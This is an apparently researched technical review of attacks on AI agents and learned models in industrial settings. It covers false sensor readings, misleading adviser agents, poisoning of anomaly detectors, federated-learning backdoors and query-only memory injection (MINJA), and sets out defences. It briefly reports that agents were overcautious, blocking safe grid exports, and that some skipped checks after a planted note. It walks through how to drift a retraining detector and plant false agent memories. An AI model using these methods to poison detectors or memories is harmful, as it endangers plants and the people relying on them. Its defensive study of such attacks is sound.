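The researchers simulated four attacks: distributed denial of service (a flood of traffic), false data injection (such as fake pressure drops and temperature spikes), replay, and adversarial inputs (small changes to an input meant to make a learned model misclassify it). None of these is data poisoning, although the paper lists it among the main risks. The researchers also say they used prompt injection but report no separate result for it.

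The team first tested the system without attacks, then attacked it with no detector in place, and finally repeated the attacks with the detector running.

### A detector that learns what normal looks like

The detector was a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator G turns random numbers z into imitation readings. The discriminator D estimates the probability that a reading x is real. In the standard form, training seeks

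min_G max_D  E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E stands for the average, over real readings in the first term and over random inputs in the second. D raises the total by telling real readings from imitations, while G lowers it by producing better imitations. After training, D can serve as a detector by itself, with a low probability counting as suspicious. Shrestha and colleagues trained the discriminator only on normal sensor data and treated significant deviations as outliers.

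This approach needs no recorded attacks, so it suits a plant that has never been attacked. But the discriminator learns to distinguish normal readings from the generator's imitations, not from attacks. If the imitations become perfect, the discriminator gives a probability of one half for every normal-looking reading, and its training does not determine its output for readings unlike any used in training. A replayed reading can also look the same as a normal one.

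An attacker can choose the size of a false reading based on the agent's usual error. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) describes false demand readings for a forecasting agent that are each off by 600 megawatts, about 1.5 times the agent's average error of 403 megawatts. A much smaller offset would achieve little because it would pass for ordinary error, and a much larger one would trip any threshold alarm.

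### What the detector caught

Without attacks, the GAN classified every input as normal and scored 100% accuracy, as would a detector that could not raise an alarm.

Without the GAN, neither framework detected any attacks. Shrestha and colleagues report that the language model consistently mistook adversarial inputs for normal ones, and they conclude that language models can explain a decision but should not be the primary classifier. Their test is too narrow to support such a general rule. They prompted the model about the state of the factory, not about whether the readings were genuine, so "normal" was a reasonable answer if the model received a replayed safe temperature.

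With the GAN running, the results were:

| Measure | CrewAI | LangFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Precision (share of alarms that were correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy (share of all cases classified correctly) | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The paper's conclusion that the GAN detected most attacks contradicts its own recall figures. LangFlow's detection rate is also inconsistent, at 0.47 in the text and 0.43 in the results table. The researchers define the detection rate by the same formula as recall and report that LangFlow missed 57% of attacks, which matches 0.43.

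Although the paper gives no sample size, its rates reveal the mix of cases. With no false alarms, every error is a missed attack. If a is the share of attacks among the cases, then

accuracy = 1 − a(1 − recall).

For CrewAI, 0.67 = 1 − 0.50a, so the share of attacks, a, is about 0.66, or two attacks for each normal case. For LangFlow, 0.60 = 1 − 0.57a, so a is about 0.70, or seven attacks for every three normal cases. A test of ten cases would produce LangFlow's recall, precision and accuracy if the detector caught three of seven attacks and flagged none of the three normal cases. The real test may have been far larger. But if it had ten cases, the false positive rate of zero is based on only three normal cases, and a detector that wrongly flags 30% of normal cases would flag none of the three about one time in three.

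This mix makes accuracy a poor measure of detection. A detector that always raised an alarm would have had an accuracy of about 0.67 in CrewAI and 0.70 in LangFlow, equal to the GAN's in one framework and higher in the other.

The comparison between the frameworks is just as fragile. Shrestha and colleagues attribute CrewAI's better scores to the way it divides work among specialised agents. But the two versions were tested on different mixes of cases. Even allowing for rounding, attacks made up at most 67.7% of CrewAI's cases and at least 68.4% of LangFlow's. If LangFlow's test included only seven attacks, detecting one more would have raised its recall to 0.57, above CrewAI's.

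The published scores also combine the results for all four attacks. The researchers plausibly attribute the misses to small manipulations that resembled normal readings. But if each attack was equally common, a detector that caught every flood and injected reading but missed every replay and adversarial input would also have a recall of 0.50. A plant would want to know which attacks were missed, since it could add a defence against replay but might not need another against crude false readings. None of the seven measures records delay, although floods do much of their harm by causing it.

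### Why half the attacks can slip past a detector with an area of 0.95

The detector gives each case a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. The ROC curve plots recall, the share of attacks caught, against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, so it measures how well the detector ranks cases across all thresholds, while recall depends on the threshold in use.

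In CrewAI, no normal case passed the threshold, so the half of the attacks that did pass it outscored every normal case. For the area to reach 0.95, the missed half must have outscored normal cases 90% of the time:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95.

The same calculation gives about 79% for the attacks that LangFlow missed. The GAN therefore ranked most missed attacks above most normal cases, but the threshold was too high to flag them.

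The area under the curve also implies that a lower threshold could catch at least 75% of the attacks in CrewAI's test cases at a false positive rate of 20%. Only 0.05 of the square lies above the curve, and if recall were below 75% at that rate, more than 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 would lie above it. The real curve may be much better. But the oven produces 5,760 readings a day, so a 20% false positive rate would mean 1,152 false alarms on a day without attacks, or one every 75 seconds.

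Whether a plant should lower the threshold depends on what an alarm does. If it only stops the agent from changing the setpoint for ten minutes, the plant can tolerate a fair number of false alarms. If it stops the production line, even one false alarm a day may be too many.

### Jamming appears only in the review

The same paper reviews 46 articles, which Shrestha and colleagues selected from 339 records in four databases. Of these articles, 52% discussed cybersecurity in depth. Their count of how many focused on agentic AI is hard to use because they report the number with a "strong" focus as both 4 and 20, and their categories add up to 47 articles instead of 46.

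The review's section on denial of service and jamming draws on an overview by Ishii, Wang and Feng of how groups of agents reach agreement under attack. That overview is about control theory and covers agents that exchange numbers, not language models. When discussing their own simulations, Shrestha and colleagues state that denial of service and jamming significantly compromised availability. But jamming was not among their four attacks, and they describe no simulated radio link. They report that flooding made the agents crash or become unresponsive, but don't state how much traffic it took or how long the system needed to recover.

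### When another agent gives bad advice

False information can also come from another agent. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* (2026), Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues at Hamburg University of Technology had a leader agent calculate the pressure loss in a water pipe with help from an adviser agent instructed to mislead it. For smooth, slow flow, the friction factor is 64 divided by the Reynolds number, which describes the flow conditions. The adviser claimed it was 25 divided by that number, which would change the answer from the correct 0.32 pascals to 0.125. Both agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and each condition had at least 30 trials.

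The leader accepted the wrong answer in 43% of trials with its standard prompt, which warned it about misleading advice, and in every trial without the warning. The rate also depended on the kind of error. In a beam calculation, the leader usually rejected a formula for the wrong cross-section, but it accepted a formula with the bending axis swapped significantly more often. In a division problem, it accepted a wrong answer that looked like rounding in half of the trials.

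The leader never accepted the wrong answer when a truthful adviser spoke before the misleading one, but accepted it in 30% of trials when the order was reversed. This suggests that the oven agent might be harder to mislead if it saw the wired sensor's value before the scheduling agent's message, although nobody appears to have tested that. When all the advisers were truthful, a warned leader kept looking for a deceiver and ran out of turns without deciding more often than an unwarned one.

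Wiesmeier and colleagues also tried stronger models as leader. GPT-4o and o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, never accepted the false friction factor. With about 30 trials, this result is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to 12%, and the team did not repeat its full set of experiments with these models. GPT-4o gave the correct pressure only 62% of the time, so it often made errors even though it resisted the adviser.

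Newer models can still fail under longer attack campaigns. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) placed five agents in a simulated nuclear control room and sent them messages for up to ten turns from sources such as a supposed regulator, manager or supplier. An attack succeeded only if the simulated plant lost one of six critical safety functions. That standard is closer to physical harm than a wrong answer in text, but the plant was a simplified text simulation.

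Between 8.7% and 12.1% of the 149 attack sessions succeeded against each of four frontier models. No session succeeded against all four, but a third of the sessions succeeded against at least one. The same defences lowered the attacks' success rate for one model and raised it for another, so a plant that changes its agent's model needs to test its defences again. For the comparison, Lee and colleagues replayed recorded messages, some of which the attacking agent had developed against a different set-up, although they describe the attacks as adaptive. An attacker who adapted to each model could succeed more often.

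### False readings and a second source

Sensor values often reach a language model as text. *RIPA* (2026) describes a robot whose software summarizes 360 distance readings as a description of the surroundings in eight directions and adds it to the model's prompt. An attacker who can publish false readings on the robot's internal network can therefore change the prompt without editing it directly.

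False readings have also caused wrong actions in an earlier type of agent system. *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026) describes an experiment by Saad and colleagues on a microgrid's digital twin, a software copy that follows the real system. False frequency measurements made the twin disconnect electrical loads unnecessarily. The attack did not require access to the AI model.

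In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) of Purdue University planted false information in industrial documents or in the prompts for processing them. Five models then produced new documents, including maintenance work orders based on sensor logs and technicians' notes. In the maintenance task, attempts to replace true information with false succeeded in 97% of trials. Across all tasks, they succeeded in 100% of trials with GPT-4o and 45% with Claude Sonnet, which the paper calls version 4.6 in one place and 5 in another. Sonnet did much worse on maintenance than its average across tasks. If each model ran the same number of trials, as the totals suggest, the attempts must have succeeded in at least 85% of Sonnet's maintenance trials, because a lower rate would have pulled the five-model average below 97% even if every attempt on the other four had succeeded.

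GPT-4o thus resisted the Hamburg adviser every time but always accepted the Purdue falsifications, probably because it could check a friction factor against knowledge from its training but had no such knowledge of a particular machine's vibration. Watson and colleagues add that a request to correct a value looks like normal use. The technician's note about the oven thermometer is such a request, and a plant cannot tell its agent to ignore all of them. Watson and colleagues suggest comparing several sources.

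In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) tested agents that decided whether solar installations on a simulated power grid could export more electricity without raising the voltage above its limit. The attacker falsified the installations' data so that unsafe requests looked safe, but the agents could also query independent meters. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 queried the meters in 89% to 100% of episodes, and none of 174 unsafe requests led to a violation. A simple script that trusted the falsified data carried out every unsafe request.

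The agents' checks were voluntary, however. When a planted note claimed that verification was unnecessary, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, while Opus approved none. Accidental errors in the grid's records caused four violations with Haiku and one with Sonnet in 23 unsafe requests. The agents were also overcautious when nothing was wrong, allowing only 68% to 76% of the extra export that would have been safe.

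Xia also tested automatic checks outside the agent. A check that relied on the same falsified data approved 95% of unsafe requests, while one that used independent meters approved 3.1% and blocked every violation caused by the planted note. An attacker who knew how the second check worked and tailored the false data to it got about 20% of unsafe requests through. For the oven, these results favour a check on the write path that reads the wired sensor directly over one that gets the temperature from the agent.

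### What GPT-4o mini can show about newer agents

The failure rates of GPT-4o mini do not apply to newer models. In the Hamburg experiment, changing only the leader's model reduced the share of misled trials from 43% to zero. A current model whose prompt warned of false readings might also detect some of Shrestha and colleagues' attacks that GPT-4o mini missed.

The GAN results depend much less on the language model. The GAN's discriminator classified the sensor data, so a better language model would not raise the discriminator's recall of 0.50 unless the designers also used the language model to detect attacks.

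A stronger model can help against a perfect replay only if it has something to compare the readings with, such as heater power or a second thermometer. The Claude agents in the power-grid experiment had independent meters, but Xia did not test them without those meters, so the results do not show how much of their success came from the models rather than the extra data.

Evidence from factories is still scarce for newer models too. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) reviews research that combines language models with groups of agents that learn by trial and reward. It found nine works that used a manufacturing simulator and none that ran on a physical shop floor.

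## Dataset experiments on poisoned training data in industrial models

Shrestha and colleagues trained their detector on readings from their own simulated sensors, so they knew the data were normal. A working plant takes its training data from the historian, alarm logs and technicians' notes, where an attacker or a careless export may have left false records. A model trained on those records can pass the error on to the agent that relies on it. Much of the experimental evidence comes from recordings of one small water-treatment plant. There, a few bad records ruined some detectors and hardly affected others, and a patient attacker could train a detector to miss a planned attack.

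### What poisoned records do to a model

A factory agent may depend on several learned models. Chigullapally and colleagues describe a camera system that finds cracks and misaligned parts in disposable gas lighters, and a maintenance model trained on three years of sensor data to predict press machine failures up to a month ahead. Poisoning can also affect anomaly detectors like Shrestha and colleagues' GAN and learned controllers like the one at ENEOS.

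Some poisoning simply makes a model less accurate. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) notes that many attacks do this by changing labels. If someone relabelled the weeks before past press failures as healthy operation, the maintenance model would learn to classify a worn press as healthy. The plant could discover this by testing the model on failures with trusted labels.

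A model with a backdoor, or hidden trigger, would pass such a test. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers stamped a small patch on a modest fraction of the training images and changed their labels. The trained model then gave the attacker's chosen answer for patched images at a very high rate, but stayed accurate on clean ones. A trigger can also make an object detector miss an object. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) adds that physical objects can serve as triggers, and that a compromised image encoder (the part that turns a picture into numbers) passes its backdoor on to every model built on it. In the lighter factory, a cracked lighter with the right mark would pass inspection, and a test set without marked lighters would not reveal the backdoor.

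Detectors that retrain on recent data are also open to a slower attack. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) describes this attack on automated greenhouses, where crop growth and the seasons keep changing what counts as normal. An attacker adds small false drifts until, weeks later, the detector accepts clearly abnormal humidity. The paper presents this as a threat but does not measure it.

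Poisoned data can affect a controller indirectly, through the simulator used to train it. ENEOS's engineers trained their controller on a simulator, and a simulator's accuracy depends on the plant data behind it. Suppose false records make a simulated oven warm by 2 °C a minute at full power, when the real oven warms by 3 °C. A controller trained on that simulator would learn to heat for 7.5 minutes to gain 15 °C. The real oven would gain 22.5 °C in that time, unless fresh readings made the controller stop sooner.

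### A slow shift in the oven's detector

Suppose a detector compares the oven's wireless thermometer with its wired sensor. The two normally agree, and the detector raises an alarm if their difference is more than 4 °C from its usual value. Every weekend the detector retrains by taking the week's average difference as the new usual value, leaving out any reading that caused an alarm.

An attacker who controls the thermometer wants it to show 165 °C while the parts are at 180 °C. A sudden change of 15 °C would trigger the alarm, so the attacker lowers the readings by 2.5 °C in the first week and by another 2.5 °C each week after that:

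| Week | False difference | Usual difference, as last learned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 °C | 0 °C | 2.5 °C |
| 2 | −5 °C | −2.5 °C | 2.5 °C |
| 3 | −7.5 °C | −5 °C | 2.5 °C |
| 6 | −15 °C | −12.5 °C | 2.5 °C |

The gap never approaches 4 °C, and in the sixth week the false reading passes as normal. But the detector now classifies true readings as abnormal, so it would raise an alarm as soon as the attacker stopped.

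Having the detector learn from a longer period slows the attacker down. If it learned from the last four weeks, its usual difference would lag further behind, and the attacker would have to slow to 1 °C a week to keep the gap at 2.5 °C. Reaching 15 °C would then take 15 weeks. A fixed limit works better. If engineers let the usual difference move no more than 5 °C from its value at installation, the attacker can never pass off an error of more than 9 °C. However, a person then has to check any sensor whose calibration has naturally drifted by more than 5 °C.

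### The first attacks on industrial detectors

In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) tried such a shift on data from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a scaled-down but fully operational plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. According to *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2019), the dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days that include 36 attacks, and each record contains 51 sensor and actuator values.

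The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the sensor values and then tries to reconstruct them. Because it has learned only from normal data, it reconstructs unusual values badly. It raises an alarm when

min_k max_i |x̂ₖᵢ − xₖᵢ| > τ,

where xₖᵢ is the value of sensor i at step k, x̂ₖᵢ its reconstruction and τ the threshold. The minimum runs over a short window of recent steps, so the worst-reconstructed sensor must be off by more than τ throughout the window.

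The attacker controlled one sensor and knew everything about the detector, including its parameters and when it retrained. The detector retrained only on data that caused no alarm, so the attacker fed in a series of false signals, each closer to the planned attack than the last. The finished detector had to raise no alarms on either the attack or normal data, which rules out the flaw in the oven example.

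Kravchik and colleagues chose seven SWaT attacks that falsify a water level, for example to make a tank overflow. When the detector looked at sequences of two time steps, their simpler method succeeded in all seven cases, usually with one to three false signals. With sequences of 30 steps, it succeeded in six cases but needed 5 to 39 false signals, and a more elaborate method, which calculates how each false signal will change the trained network, succeeded in only four.

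Two choices made the attacker's work easier. The first was the default threshold of 0.2 on a scale where each sensor's normal range had a width of 1, so a reading could be off by a fifth of that range without an alarm. Kravchik and colleagues found that 0.05 would still have caused no false positives on SWaT, and that many attacks failed at 0.1. The second was to model only three or four signals per attack. In an earlier 2020 preprint, *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai had found a working poison for only four of ten attacks, and adding two related sensors prevented poisoning completely for three attacks. They concluded that such detectors could not easily be manipulated, which looks too optimistic given the later results. But their finding about extra sensors still suggests a simple defence.

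Running two detectors with different sequence lengths also delayed the attack but did not prevent it. On artificial signals, the attack succeeded after 8 false signals against a short-sequence detector, 5 against a long-sequence one, and 62 against the two together. Those 62 signals amount to about six times as much data as the original training set, and an operator might well notice something in the time it takes to inject them.

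*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) also tested attackers who lacked complete knowledge of the detector, again on artificial signals. Of 32 successful poisons, 13 still worked when the defender trained the same network with one alternative optimisation method, and 9 worked with another. Poison made for short sequences usually worked on detectors with longer ones, but poison made for longer sequences mostly failed on detectors with shorter ones. Against a different kind of network, the poison failed in all 70 configurations. Keeping the detector's design secret therefore offers some protection, but that protection may be weak, because the poison reduced the second network's error signal about as much as the first's, though not enough to hide the attack.

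### How little bad data it takes

Records of past attacks can poison training data if they slip into the "normal" archive through a missing label, a misaligned time window or a careless merging of files. The attacker then needs neither a detector that retrains nor a carefully calculated signal. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detectors on SWaT. They added attack records amounting to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set, choosing them either at random or for their closeness to the average normal record. In a third test, they added slight noise to normal records instead. The attacker knew the general set-up and the features but not the detector's parameters, and could not alter the data used for choosing thresholds or for the final test.

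The score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

| Detector | What makes a record suspicious | F1 with clean data | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Poor reconstruction of a 30-step sequence | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Sparser surroundings than its neighbours have | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based | Other records all lie in similar directions from it | 0.874 | 0.674 |
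| Autoencoder | Poor reconstruction of a single record | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Large distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position outside a learned boundary | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Poor reconstruction from the main directions of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram-based | Rare values on individual sensors | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based | Large distance from the main clusters | 0.754 | 0.182 |
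| Isolation forest | Few random splits needed to isolate it | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Robust covariance | Large distance from a trimmed centre | 0.726 | 0.126 |

At 1% random injection, the local outlier factor's score had already dropped to about 0.40, the nearest-neighbours score to 0.34 and the angle-based detector's to 0.31. In the full training set, 1% is about 46 minutes of attack data among 77 hours of normal operation. In their worst tests, these three detectors scored between 0.20 and 0.22. A detector that flagged every record would also have scored 0.22, because 12% of the records were attacks.

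The nearest-neighbour detector classifies a record as normal if it lies close to the training data, so a few attack records in that data make it accept every similar attack later on. PCA and the histogram summarise the whole training set, which a small share of attack records barely changes.

The size of the collapse partly reflects how Ozbek and colleagues divided the data. For most detectors they split the records at random, so the poisoned training data and the test data could contain neighbouring seconds of the same attack. Poisoning would probably help an attacker less if the new attack resembled nothing in the training data. On the other hand, the poisoning was crude. Ozbek and colleagues cite 2009 work by Rubinstein and others in which deliberately designed poison distorted detectors based on PCA, so PCA's small loss here shows only that it tolerates poison that was not designed to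 distort it.

A detector can withstand poisoning and still be weak. The isolation forest performed no worse after poisoning, but it missed 42% of attacks even with clean training data, compared with 31% for PCA and 14% for the local outlier factor. A plant that trusts its archived data has reason to prefer the local outlier factor, while one that doesn't would be safer with PCA. Added noise hardly affected any detector, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the noise was only 15% of each sensor's usual variation and didn't push readings in any particular direction.

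### When several plants train one model

In federated learning, each plant trains a shared model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates and sends the new model back. This keeps production data private but prevents the server from inspecting the data behind an update.

The standard method averages the updates, giving more weight to plants with more data. Suppose ten plants have equal weight, and nine send a change of +1 for some parameter while the tenth sends −29. The average is then −2, and the model moves in the wrong direction. A malicious plant can gain more influence by overstating how much data it has, unless the server can check. It can also insert a trigger. The greenhouse threat model describes a compromised facility whose update trains the shared model to misbehave at one unusual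 combination of carbon dioxide level and nutrient conductivity, which the attacker can later create at a different site. According to *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems*, plain averaging is the norm in that industry, and one participant among a few facilities has far more influence than one phone among millions.

Robust aggregation rules replace the average. Trimmed mean and the median treat each parameter as the oven agent treated its five temperatures, dropping the extremes or keeping only the middle value. Krum considers each update as a whole and selects the one that lies closest to its neighbours. With n plants, of which up to f may be malicious, it gives update uᵢ the score

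s(i) = Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖²,

summed over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to uᵢ, and keeps the update with the lowest score. *Secure and Private Federated Learning* (2025) gives the condition 2 + 2f < n. A company with four plants therefore gets no guarantee against even one malicious plant, and with five it can tolerate one. Someone also has to guess f in advance, as *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) points out. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates for steadier training, and a rule called Bulyan then applies a trimmed mean to the updates that Multi-Krum has selected.

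The rules behave very differently when honest plants disagree. In this example, one of seven plants is malicious and sends −10 for a parameter. In the first case, the honest plants have similar ovens and send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. In the second, two of the honest plants have a new type of oven, and the six send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 3.9 and 4.1.

| Rule | Similar plants | Two plants with new ovens |
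|---|---|---|
| Average of the honest plants alone | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Plain average | −0.57 | 0.29 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 0.96 | 1.58 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Krum, f = 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

When the plants are similar, all three robust rules nearly undo the attack. But with the new ovens, the median and Krum effectively ignore two honest plants, whose operators then receive a model that may treat their normal operation as a fault. The trimmed mean keeps more of those plants' contribution, but it also gives more influence to an attacker who sends a value such as 3.5, which looks ordinary beside 3.9 and 4.1.

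*SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning in federated learning, identifies Krum, a rule for combining participants' updates, as the first of its kind proven to withstand Byzantine participants. Such a proof covers an attacker who knows the rule and sends the most harmful update possible, but it requires that honest updates not differ too much. Measurements on industrial sensor data are harder to find. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) describes an earlier industrial benchmark as limited to generic classification tasks. It tests attacks against defences in a five-by-four grid, on models that predict aircraft-engine wear, and uses Krum against a backdoor triggered by particular sensor values. It reports a tension between resisting attackers and serving participants with different data, in line with a 2022 proof by Farhadkhani and colleagues that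 robust learning becomes impossible when honest participants differ too widely. Grouping plants with similar equipment before combining their updates would ease the problem but leave fewer plants in each group, and Krum needs at least five.

### Cleaning, tracing and undoing

Sanitisation removes suspicious records before training. Suppose a plant has 100 records of fan bearings that lasted 30 days on average after reaching a certain vibration level. An attacker adds five false records of 130 days, which raises the average to 34.8. A filter that discards anything more than 30 days from the average removes all five. To evade it, the attacker needs 15 more false records, adding 20 of 55 days each, which pass the filter and raise the average to 34.2.

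*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) describes an attack that balances damage to the model against the risk of discovery. It targets models that predict a number, such as those used in predictive maintenance and quality control. The attacks got past existing defences even though the attacker had prepared them on a standard model. The paper also introduces BayesClean, a filter that checks where each record lies within the model's uncertainty about its predictions, and this reduced the damage. That result applies to an attacker who expects some kind of filter, but one who knew BayesClean's rule could create records that just pass it. For images, *AutoDetect* (2025) considers using defect detectors from industrial inspection to find poisoned training images for military object detection. It favours flagging suspicious images over deleting them at once, which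 would also suit a factory, since a rare but genuine fault can look like poisoned data.

Kravchik and colleagues tested lower thresholds, longer sequences and paired detectors against an attacker who knew about these defenses. The defenses made poisoning slower and sometimes impossible, and they reduced detection performance only slightly. For example, lengthening the sequence from 1 to 40 steps lowered the detector's F1 score on SWaT from 0.846 to 0.824.

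Data provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from and who has changed it since. It would help against the badly merged archives that Ozbek and colleagues imitate, because an engineer could trace a file back to an attack period. Ozbek and colleagues call for controls on the integrity of training data but tested none. The record would show no tampering in Kravchik's attack, because the false values come from the sensor itself and nobody alters them afterwards.

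A plant can require every new model to pass a test on held-out trusted data. Ozbek and colleagues gave each detector a clean, labelled set for choosing its threshold, but this alone did not protect the local outlier factor from poisoning. A plant that also compared the old and new models' scores on that set would have noticed a fall from 0.88 to 0.40 and kept the old model. The researchers did not test this check or an attacker who expected it. Kravchik's experiments came close to such a test, because their attacker had to keep the retrained detector from raising alarms on clean normal data and usually succeeded. The trusted set therefore needs examples of attacks as well as normal operation, though an attacker who knows which examples it holds can prepare a different attack. A model with a hidden trigger also passes unless the set happens to contain that trigger.

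Rollback restores an earlier model and its data. In the oven example, if a plant had kept only the last four weekly versions and discovered the attack in the sixth week, all four would have been trained on false readings. Rolling back would also discard the model's adaptation to real changes in the process. Kravchik and colleagues cite a case in which drift between two recordings of one testbed made the older detector useless. Neither their experiments nor those of Ozbek and colleagues include a rollback, so they don't measure how well it would work against an attacker who waited for the clean copies to expire.

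### What a recording leaves out

SWaT's normal data cover seven days, which is too short to include a shift that takes weeks and is hidden among changes of season or raw material. Kravchik and colleagues also had no access to the plant and did not know the true sensor values during the recorded attacks, so they recreated the attacks by altering normal data.

The larger gap is that recorded data does not respond to an attack. In a running plant, the controllers act on each false reading, and their actions change the other sensors' readings. Kravchik and colleagues (2022) therefore used a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant, with twenty controllers. The attacker's goal was to make the plant shut down some time after the tampering ended. The controllers corrected small false readings, and large ones caused an immediate shutdown. The poisoning also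 left the plant more fragile, so weaker attacks could shut it down, perhaps before the attacker was ready.

To cope with this, the team trained one model to predict how the plant would react to the poison and another to predict a shutdown. With these models, all four planned attacks succeeded after 4 to 11 false signals. In three cases the detector raised no alert, and in the fourth, alerts fell from 349 to 71, all just before the shutdown. The more elaborate poisoning method was too erratic to use. The attacker could also rehearse on an exact copy of the plant, which few real attackers would have.

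The oven's agent would also respond, reading 177.5 °C in the first week and raising the target by 2.5 °C. By the fourth week the parts would be at 190 °C, and someone inspecting the coatings might notice the damage before the detector had fully learned to ignore the attack. An agent that compared the two sensors might instead correctly conclude that the thermometer reads low and keep a correction in its log. By the sixth week the correction would be 15 degrees and the parts would be fine. If the attacker then restored the true readings, the agent would mistake 180 °C for 195 °C and try to lower the target by 15 degrees to 165 °C, though the write path would stop it at 170 °C. The poisoned detector would finally raise an alarm, but in response to the true readings.

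## Tests of general-purpose agents with poisoned memory and overloaded computation

The agent in the oven example went wrong when the attacker restored the true readings, because its own log contained a correction. Many agents keep such a memory, and an attacker who can add a false entry to it doesn't have to tamper with a sensor or a training run. An attacker could also leave the agent's information intact but give its language model so much to process that it decides too late. Researchers have tried both attacks on agents that query medical records, shop online, answer questions, write code or serve customers. None of the experiments below ran in a plant, so their success rates apply to a factory agent only if it stores, retrieves and computes in a similar way.

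### How one false record steers later decisions

A language model starts each request without any memory of earlier ones. The software around it stores past cases, typically the request together with the agent's reasoning and decision, and copies the most relevant ones into the next prompt. It can search manuals and maintenance logs in the same way. Usually an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For a new request with list a and a stored text with list b, the software calculates

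similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

and retrieves the few texts with the highest values. The formula measures only resemblance, and a false record can resemble the request as closely as a true one.

In the earlier oven example, the agent's memory contains a false record that the thermometer reads ten degrees high. The agent corrects readings of 180, 185 and 190 °C to 170, 175 and 180, so it raises the target twice, to 190 °C, and then leaves it there. It stores these three decisions as new cases, each of which applies the false correction. If the agent retrieves three cases for each decision, all three may now be its own, and deleting the original record will no longer repair the memory.

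*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes a trade-off in which agents that readily store and retrieve memories do better on long tasks but also give attackers more ways to attack them.

### Poisoning a memory by asking questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that uses ordinary requests to poison the memory of an agent whose users share one memory. Earlier attacks often assumed that the attacker could edit the memory directly. In one version of MINJA, the attacker wants a hospital agent to return patient B's data whenever someone asks about patient A. The attacker asks a harmless question about A and adds a claim that A's data has moved to B's file. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning, and the software stores the question and the reasoning as a past case. The attacker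 then asks similar questions, gradually removing the added claim. The agent still includes the claim in its reasoning because it imitates the cases it retrieves. In the end, the memory contains normal-looking questions about A, each paired with reasoning that leads to B.

Dong and colleagues tested agents that query hospital databases, shop in a simulated web store and answer multiple-choice exam questions. For each combination of task and model, they tried nine pairs of victim and target. For each pair, they sent 10 or 15 attack requests, mixed with 30 or 50 requests from normal users on other subjects. They then asked new questions about the victim and counted the answers that contained the false reasoning.

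| Task | Model | Attack requests that produced the false reasoning | Later answers misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, swapped patients | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Hospital records, swapped drugs | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Web shop, swapped products | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Web shop, swapped products | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam questions | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Exam questions | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

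On average, 98.2% of the injections and 76.8% of the later attacks succeeded. In the web shop, GPT-4o followed the false records more often than GPT-4, so the newer model did not offer better protection. Average performance on unrelated requests fell by less than two percentage points in the hospital and the shop, which is too little for an operator to notice. It fell by 10 points on the exam questions.

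The normal users in this experiment never asked about the victim, so the memory held little true information that the agent could retrieve instead of the false records. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on hospital records, with and without legitimate records already in memory. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials with GPT-4o mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. When it started with six legitimate records, two of them about the victim, the rates fell to about 6% and zero. They rose to 38% and 27% when the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, because false records that matched the request less closely then also reached the prompt.

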